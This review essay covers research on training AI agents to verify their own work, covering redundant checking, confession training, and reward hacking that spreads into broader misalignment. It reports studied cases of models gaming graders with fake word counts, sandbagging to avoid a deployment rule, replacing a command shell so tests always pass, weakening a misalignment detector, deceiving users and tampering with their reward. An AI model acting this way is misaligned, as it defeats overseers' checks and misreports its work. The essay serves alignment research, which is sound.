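An agent that searches the web can also learn to check what it finds. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, such as how long the eggs of a pictured bird take to hatch. In their method, SVRL, the agent marks each search result 1 if it seems useful and 0 if not. During training, GPT-5, with access to the correct answer, provides reference marks.

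The main part of the reward is the correctness of the final answer, which is 0 or 1, multiplied by several factors. One factor measures how well the agent's marks agree with GPT-5's, and others cover when the agent searches and which queries it proposes. Because a wrong answer makes the product zero, the agent can't collect this reward for checking alone, but training also doesn't reward careful checks in failed runs.

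A version without the marks answered 59.9% of questions correctly on the FVQA test set and 57.0% on InfoSeek. With the marks, accuracy was 64.2% and 64.7%. Having GPT-5 filter queries and search results at test time, without seeing the answer, gave only 60.6% and 58.3%.

The gains also carried over to three sets of questions outside the training data. Full SVRL reached 60.3% accuracy on MMSearch, compared with 53.8% for the strongest earlier method, and 57.8% on LiveVQA, compared with 48.4%. On SimpleVQA, the gain was less than a point. These comparisons include all of SVRL's changes, so we can't tell from them how much of the transfer comes from learning to check evidence.

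One result suggests that the agent may not have become much better at using evidence. Among wrong answers, the share for which the agent had already retrieved relevant evidence rose from 30.1% to 37.0%. Because SVRL gave fewer wrong answers overall, these cases made up about 13% of all questions both before and after. Errors from failing to search when necessary fell sharply, so better decisions about searching may explain much of the improvement. But if SVRL also finds relevant evidence more often, it may still be using that evidence better than before.

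### Training only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) tried to train reflection as a general skill in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*. When a model fails a problem, it writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the reflection tokens. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, so the model learns to diagnose failures but not to detect them.

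Bensal and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models had to call software functions with the right parameters. In the other, Countdown, they had to combine three or four numbers into an equation that gives a target value. The table shows the average improvement from training, in percentage points.

| Task | First attempt | Second attempt, after reflection |
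|---|---|---|
| Function calling | +7.8 | +9.0 |
| Countdown | +12.3 | +16.0 |

Most of the gain appeared on the first attempt, before the model had written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflection improved reasoning in general. However, a reflection on a failed equation can include a better equation, and rewarding that reflection then trains the model to solve the task directly. Comparing the method with ordinary GRPO on the same problems would help show whether the reflection matters.

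They also tested whether the models had lost other skills, using four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The method caused little forgetting. More than half of the 40 scores fell, but only three changed by 1 point or more. The largest losses were 2.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.0 on MATH, both from the 7B model trained on Countdown.

The same results are evidence against a general improvement in reasoning. Five of the six models trained on Countdown did worse on GSM8K, and the sixth gained only 0.1 points, although both tasks involve arithmetic. Since the models could not reflect and retry on these benchmarks, the results don't show whether the reflection skill transfers. Bensal and colleagues leave that question to future work.

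*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) rewards reflections that help with several tasks at once. A model reads a batch of an agent's runs and rewrites the agent's standing instructions. The agent then repeats the same tasks, and the model's reward depends on how well the agent performs across the whole batch, so advice that suits only one task adds little to the reward. Because the tasks are repeated, the reward doesn't directly measure whether the advice helps with new ones.

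The benefits of RLCR and ANTE also extended beyond their training tasks, but neither result shows that an agent that learns to check one kind of work can check another equally well.

### From short runs to long ones

Little of this evidence comes from long runs. Chen and colleagues, Bensal and colleagues, and *V1* trained their models on problems with a single answer. *To Mix or To Merge* also tested checks on single answers, even for the model trained as an agent. SVRL's published examples involve only a few searches. StraTA and R3L use simulated households and shops, where runs can last for tens of turns, but neither tests whether checks learned in short runs still work in longer ones.

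The closest positive result is from ReVeal, which trained on at most three turns of programming but kept improving up to turn 19. Sinha and colleagues prompted models to check their work, but the benefit didn't last as well because the checks used up the context in some models.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), training command-line agents on the longest runs helped on tasks that required recovery from errors, but hurt on some tasks that agents trained on shorter runs could already solve. In one task, the agent often wrote a working script for collecting data from a website, noticed a minor formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it. In another, the number of steps per run rose from 13.0 to 23.1, and the agent succeeded in three of eight attempts instead of five. Eight attempts are too few to establish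 a drop in success, but the extra steps fit the same pattern of continuing after the work is good enough.

Some checks help on long tasks without any training. *VeriHarness* (2026) has an agent's own model compare several attempts at an office-style task and look for evidence on the points where they disagree. For each of two models, revising the work using that evidence raised the average score by more than six points over a single attempt. The system records the evidence and verdict for every claim it checks. The paper proposes training agents on these records but has not yet tested this.

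*Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a research agent that has learned to check its work during long investigations. A line in its system prompt turns the checking on. Running the agent on the same long tasks with and without that line would measure how much the trained check contributes, though the comparison would have to account for the extra turns that checking uses.

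## What else does training self-checks change?

Training an agent to check its work can change its behavior as well as its scores. The best-measured side effect is that models keep checking after they have found the right answer. Researchers know less about whether rewarding an agent for honest reports changes the conduct it reports on, or whether cheating on a check leads to other misconduct. Nobody has directly tested the argument that agents trained to question their plans will begin to question their values.

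### Checking after the answer is found

Training can increase checking even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers and valid formatting. As accuracy rose, the model used more words associated with checking, both before and after the right answer first appeared. Only the earlier checks could have helped it find the answer. A likely cause of the increase is that GRPO shares credit across the whole output, so it also rewards a needless check at the end of a successful one. Longer outputs could also explain part of the increase, since the measure is a count of words.

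Process rewards can make a model check its answers more often. *PAPO* (2026) compares a model trained only on outcomes with one whose reasoning was also graded. On competition problems that both solved, the model with graded reasoning included an explicit check in 47.7% of its answers, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-only model. For example, both found that $x = 9$ solves $\log_2(\log_2(2x-2)) = 2$, but only the model with graded reasoning put 9 back into the equation. According to *PAPO*, the grader gave higher marks to answers with such a check, so training reinforced checking. The checks may still have been useful even though these answers were right, because the model had no correct answers to compare them against.

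Whether checks are worth the extra tokens depends on how often they correct an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Reflection after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after settling on a final answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguished rechecking a derived result from rethinking, in which a model changes its strategy, and found that models recheck much more often than is useful.

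The models in *First Try Matters* also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though the break-even condition implies that checks are most useful on problems where first answers are often wrong.

Training a model to state its confidence may help it focus its checks where it is less sure. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) fine-tuned a model on confidence statements, without reinforcement learning or examples of checking. The model then reasoned for longer and checked more often when its confidence was low, including on unfamiliar tasks. It isn't clear whether the checks caused the corrections that followed, because the study did not measure how the model performed when it was prevented from checking.

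Agents also keep working after they have solved a task. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when coding agents first produced a correct patch and when they stopped, using five models on three benchmarks. In the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch. Agents spent most of those steps on verification and exploration, and their later edits sometimes broke the fix. But the percentages overstate the waste, because an agent must run at least one test to confirm that its patch is correct, and that test counts as a step after the solution.

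### What repeated checks cost

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured the resources used by repeated checks on 24 coding tasks. The study varied the prompt and the harness but did not train the agents. A language model that was not told which prompt each agent had received read 2,801 runs and rated how much the agent rechecked facts it had already settled.

| Level of redundant verification | Runs | Median cost, relative to none | Median tool calls |
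|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.48 | 8 |
| Level 2 | 168 | 2.36 | 9 |
| Level 3 or more | 213 | 18.25 | 15 |

Agents that rechecked more did not succeed more often. But rechecking probably doesn't account for the whole 18-fold difference in cost, since tool calls rose only 2.5-fold. The harness may explain much of the rest. With the same model, task and prompt, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as PI.DEV, the other harness. Tests made up about half of Claude Code's tool calls, compared with 22% of PI.DEV's. If most of the level 3 runs used Claude Code, its higher cost would make rechecking look more expensive than it is.

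The prompt comparison gives a better estimate of the effect of extra checks. When the prompt required unusual certainty, agents made a median of 1.75 more tool calls after their work had succeeded and wrote 1.3 to 1.9 times as much reasoning. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times. Success rates did not improve, but the tasks were easy and left little room for improvement. In a related comparison, agents with the ordinary prompt already succeeded 96.5% of the time.

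Telling agents to stop early can also do harm. When Weinberger and Hozez used an ambiguous specification, agents told to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop failed the hidden tests in three of five runs. They had not read a requirements file in the project that would have resolved the ambiguity. Agents given the ordinary prompt passed in all five runs.

### When further work spoils a correct answer

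In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmless repetition from "harmful overthinking", in which a model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, made it answer at once, and recorded where the right answer first appeared. If $z_i$ is 1 when the answer after step $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, harmful overthinking means that some earlier $z_i$ is 1 but the final $z_N$ is 0.

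On MMStar, a set of questions about images, the model VL-Rethinker answered 62.7% correctly without written reasoning and 63.0% with it. It would have scored 76.7% if it had stopped reasoning the first time it had the right answer. The 13.7-point difference between 63.0% and 76.7% is its rate of harmful overthinking.

No agent could achieve that gain in practice, because choosing the stopping point requires the answer key. Random switching between answers can also be counted as harmful overthinking. Suppose a model picks at random between two answers, one of them correct, at each of five points. It has the right answer at least once in 97% of attempts but ends with it in only 50%, so 47% of attempts count as harmful overthinking. Stopping earlier without the answer key would still give 50% accuracy.

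Caldarella and colleagues found a higher rate on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which is some evidence that lucky guesses are not the main explanation. Shortening the reasoning cut harmless repetition by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that wrong solutions to mathematics problems contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct solutions of the same length. Difficult problems could cause both, so this does not prove that the reflection caused the errors. The paper proposes dividing credit among segments of the reasoning, so that training discourages reflection that leads to wrong answers and keeps reflection that corrects them.

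A small test by the startup TryAI shows the same problem in a task with visible drafts. Four models copied paintings with simulated pencils and could inspect their canvas at any time. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that all eight scored drawings ended below their best intermediate score. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times and did best at around the fifth review. Scores that only fluctuate would also usually end below their peak, because the last of many drafts is rarely the best, but the result is still evidence that the later reviews brought no steady improvement. Keeping the best-scoring draft would have avoided the decline, but an agent can do that only if it has a reliable score.

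In longer tasks, agents can also stop too soon. *Incident-Arena* (2026) had agents repair faults in running computer systems within an hour. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. In 329 of the failures, the agent violated a safety limit, often by changing a setting it had already corrected. Most of the others failed because the agent did not clear damage left by the fault, such as a backlog of requests, or because it stopped before the system recovered. A penalty on all checking might prevent some of the safety violations, but it would probably make agents more likely to leave damage uncleared or stop too soon.

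Choosing which steps to check is more promising. In a preliminary experiment for *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when every step was checked, at 2.32 times the cost of an agent without the added checks. When only 4% of steps were checked, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. In the main experiment, the system checked 3.43% of steps, which raised success from 75.47% to 77.20% and added 9% to the cost. The gain is only about nine tasks, so the saving in cost is the clearer result.

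### Rewarding honest confessions

A self-check can also cover the agent's conduct. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model first answers as usual. Another message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. An agent that had edited the calendar library's tests to make them pass would admit this in an honest confession.

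OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. A separate reward model scores only the honesty and completeness of the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. The reward is decoupled, as in Africa and Ting's Honest condition, but unlike theirs it also rewards accurate reports. A model that cheats can keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

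OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model had a 4.4% probability of breaking an instruction and then not confessing. Because this figure combines both events, calculating the share of violations the model confessed to also requires knowing how often it broke instructions. That share would be 78% if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, and 93% if it broke them in 60%.

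The judge can score confessions without access to the truth, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat. Cheating earns more reward for the answer. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. Telling the truth earns more reward for the confession if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time.

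OpenAI tested this by using a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge counted badly. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the true count was. This made the judge worse at detecting failures in the answers. But the model's confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues add that confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it was not confessing every time.

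In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. The exception was a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), where the model became less likely to give a full confession. In most of the cases without a full confession, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

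Confessions are less useful for catching honest mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error the model had not noticed. An agent that believes 1900 was a leap year would sincerely report that its repair was correct. Confessions also follow a fixed structure, so they may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. For some kinds of behaviour, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning.

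It is still unclear whether confession training changes the model's main answers. OpenAI compared the model with a control trained without confessions, but neither its announcement nor the follow-up gives the result for main answers. Training could affect them even though the rewards are separate, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confessions. Practice at admitting faults might make a model more careful, or it might make the model more likely to cheat and then admit it. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal misconduct rather than prevent it.

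### Could gaming a check lead to worse behaviour?

An agent that can game its self-check, for instance by inflating a grade, gets practice at reward hacking. If the habit stayed within that task, the harm would be limited to poor work and a misleading verdict. Several studies have examined whether reward hacking leads to misconduct in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

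In a 2025 Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive users about its goals and cooperate with imaginary wrongdoers. When asked to help with code for the study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in chats but not in programming tasks.

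When the training prompt permitted reward hacking, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less misconduct elsewhere. Strict warnings against hacking had the opposite effect. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced part of this result with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. In one setting, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes.

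Most of the models learned to cheat, but they showed other misconduct less consistently. In the runs where the Olmo models learned to cheat after training on the documents, the average rate of misconduct across four tests was 6% to 13%. Much of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was as high as 65%. Compared with a control that used the same reinforcement learning without loopholes, the increase in misconduct was clear for the larger Olmo model but less certain for the smaller one. Two of the four models had also become more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning.

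*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a second independent replication, with four or five training runs in each setting. Reward hacking increased misalignment, and permission to hack reduced it. Golechha and colleagues had found less clear benefits from permission.

Another experiment trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints. Both models learned a wide range of cheats, mostly in software tasks. For example, GPT-OSS replaced the computer's command shell with a program that always reported success. Both models then cheated more often in some unfamiliar environments, but they showed almost no new misconduct on Anthropic's tests. Telling them during training that cheating was unacceptable did not change this. Both models can become misaligned, however, since they did so after imitating insecure code.

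Anthropic has since trained a larger model on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the model took severe and unauthorised actions in simulations to satisfy a grader or get a high score, and would tamper with its own reward. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misconduct would bring no reward. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

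| Study | Where the model learned about the cheats | Misconduct beyond the trained cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Hints before reinforcement learning | Deception, sabotage and cooperation with wrongdoers |
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompts or synthetic documents | Some, but uneven across models and tests |
| Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment | Exploration during reinforcement learning | Almost none apart from cheating on other tasks |
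| Qi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in 80 production environments | Severe when a grader was evident |

Hints and documents may have taught models to connect cheating with bad character, which would explain why there was so little misconduct in the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment. But the studies also differ in their models, environments and tests, so we can't attribute the difference to any one factor. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that reward hacking can be dangerous even if a model does not develop a generally malicious character.

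None of these studies isolates the effect of self-checks, because the models learned to defeat outside graders and no study varied whether a model's own verdict set its reward. The effect of permission also makes it uncertain whether the findings apply to grade inflation, since a model asked to grade itself may not treat a generous grade as forbidden. A direct test could compare how the models from Africa and Ting's Control, Honest and Selfgrade conditions behave on unrelated tests of misconduct.

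Ordinary safety tests might miss such an effect. Qi and colleagues found it hard to tell from standard behavioural evaluations that their model was misaligned. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic also acknowledges that pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment of that severity.

### Could stepping back lead an agent to question its values?

Another proposed route from better self-checks to misalignment, besides cheating, comes from alignment research. The argument is that competent agents could become misaligned by learning to step back, which means dropping an approach that no longer looks promising and choosing again based on the higher goal.

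The argument uses a distinction between two kinds of alignment. An agent with reflective alignment would keep its intended values after examining them thoroughly. An agent with unreflective alignment behaves well in practice but would change its values if it examined them. In this argument, unreflective alignment is the more realistic aim, because values that must survive reflection have to be specified very precisely. But developers who rely on it have to prevent the agent from thinking certain thoughts. The argument that this will become difficult has four premises.

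Its first premise is that long tasks require stepping back. Suppose there are five ways to attempt the calendar repair, each takes 40 turns, only one works, and the others show signs of failure after 10 turns. An agent that tries them in random order needs 60 turns on average if it abandons an attempt when those signs appear, and 120 if it completes every failed attempt. If it abandons failing attempts but also spends a turn reconsidering after every turn of work, it again needs 120, so the skill is to step back at the right time.

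This premise is plausible when the right approach is unknown. After Samanta and colleagues trained MIRA's decisions, its agents repeated minor variants of unproductive ideas less often. But MAKER completed over a million moves without reconsidering its strategy, because the strategy was known in advance. A harness can also start a fresh attempt when progress stops, so the model itself may not need the skill of stepping back.

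The second premise is that stepping back generalises widely. A person steps back many times a day, whether proving a theorem or looking for a light switch. An agent would likewise practise the skill in every kind of task, which should help it carry over to new ones. The best support comes from *To Mix or To Merge*, which found that training on tool use improved process checks even on tasks without tools. But those checks involve judging a completed chain of reasoning, which is different from abandoning a plan.

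The third premise is that a general skill of stepping back to reconsider would extend to the agent's values. The ideal rule is to step back exactly when doing so would change the current subgoal. An agent that steps back earlier wastes time, because it resumes the same plan, and one that waits longer wastes work on a plan it will abandon. By definition, an unreflectively aligned agent would change its goals if it examined them, so under this rule it would reconsider even the subgoal of doing what humans ask.

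This step has two problems. First, an agent can't know whether reconsidering will change its plan until it has done so, so it must rely on signs such as repeated test failures. In the calendar repair, a failing test suggests that the current approach is wrong, but it is little evidence about whether the agent should be helping its user at all. Even within familiar tasks, current models seem far from the ideal rule, as the studies of redundant checking show. Second, the argument assumes that obeying humans is a means to some other goal. If obedience is one of the agent's final goals, the agent has no higher goal by which to judge it.

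The last premise, that reflection on values destroys unreflective alignment, is true by definition, so the question is whether the values an agent learns in training would change under reflection. The author imagines asking GPT-4 to resolve 1,000 conflicts between being helpful, harmless and honest. Its decisions might depend on accidental differences in how strongly it had learned each value, and might lead to principles its developers never intended. One critic accepts the first three premises but considers the last one the weakest, and expects bad goals to come from ordinary overgeneralisation in unusual cases rather than from an attempt to resolve inner conflicts. Reflection could also leave good values intact or correct bad ones, and the thought experiment doesn't show how often each would happen.

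### Doubts, a reply and a proposed limit

The author is uncertain about the argument because it depends on all four premises being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were. The author also worries that the reasoning relies on intuitions about how minds must work, which may not apply to AI systems.

Humans may be a counterexample. People often reconsider a failed approach to a small task but rarely question their highest goals. They may stay in an unsuitable career for years out of habit, yet still be able to do valuable research. If AI systems were similar, developers might get useful work from them without the systems reflecting much on their values.

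The critic replies that people reconsider their goals mainly when something fails, and most life plans are easy enough that they rarely fail. Developers want AI systems to do much harder work, such as original research, where whole approaches fail repeatedly. Each failure could lead an agent to question a higher goal. The author agrees that this weakens the comparison with humans, and recalls that failures in alignment research led to doubts about working in the field at all.

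The author still thinks developers could let an agent step back during tasks but block it from doing so when this extends to its own values. If the agent failed more often, developers would have more attempts to block. The approach would fail if a blocked agent put more and more effort into getting around the restriction, or if the blocking made the agent useless for other work.

Another proposal is to train agents to recover only from recent mistakes. Developers would measure how long an agent takes, on average, to notice a mistake at each level of its plan. They would train for quick recovery at the lowest levels, using artificial tasks with deliberate errors, and treat quick recovery at the highest levels as dangerous. An agent might then soon notice a bad edit to the calendar library but continue for a long time with a mistaken theory of the bug. Someone would restart it when it got stuck.

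This proposal conflicts with the argument's second premise. If stepping back generalises far, practice with recent mistakes should also make an agent better at questioning higher goals. But if training can confine the skill to low levels, the original danger is smaller than suggested. The restriction would also be a disadvantage on long tasks, where a wrong decision at the start can waste the most work.

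### How to test the argument

The most direct of several proposed evaluations copies an agent in the middle of a task and makes one copy reconsider its approach. If that copy chooses a new approach, the agent should have reconsidered at that point. If it resumes the old one, reconsidering wasted time. Repeating this at many points would measure how closely an agent follows the ideal rule for when to reconsider, and whether training on long tasks improves its timing.

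A second evaluation would measure the same skill in areas where the agent can do short tasks but has not trained on long ones. The author recommends using software engineering rather than testing reflection on values directly, because by the time an agent did well on the direct tests, the danger might already be close.

Further evaluations would test control over the agent's thoughts. A program could stop a model from writing certain numbers in its reasoning, such as factors of 20, and record whether the model expresses them another way. Researchers could also block some thoughts throughout a long task to see whether the agent's general performance declines. These tests assume that the important reasoning appears in the text, but Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models wrote about solving a problem honestly and then cheated.

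These evaluations appear to have no published results. *Termination Lag* comes closest to the first one, because it compares when an agent stopped with when it could have stopped. But it is easier to judge when a successful task is finished than when a failing plan should be abandoned. An experiment on stepping back would need copies of the same unfinished run, with some made to reconsider, others left to continue, and everything else unchanged.
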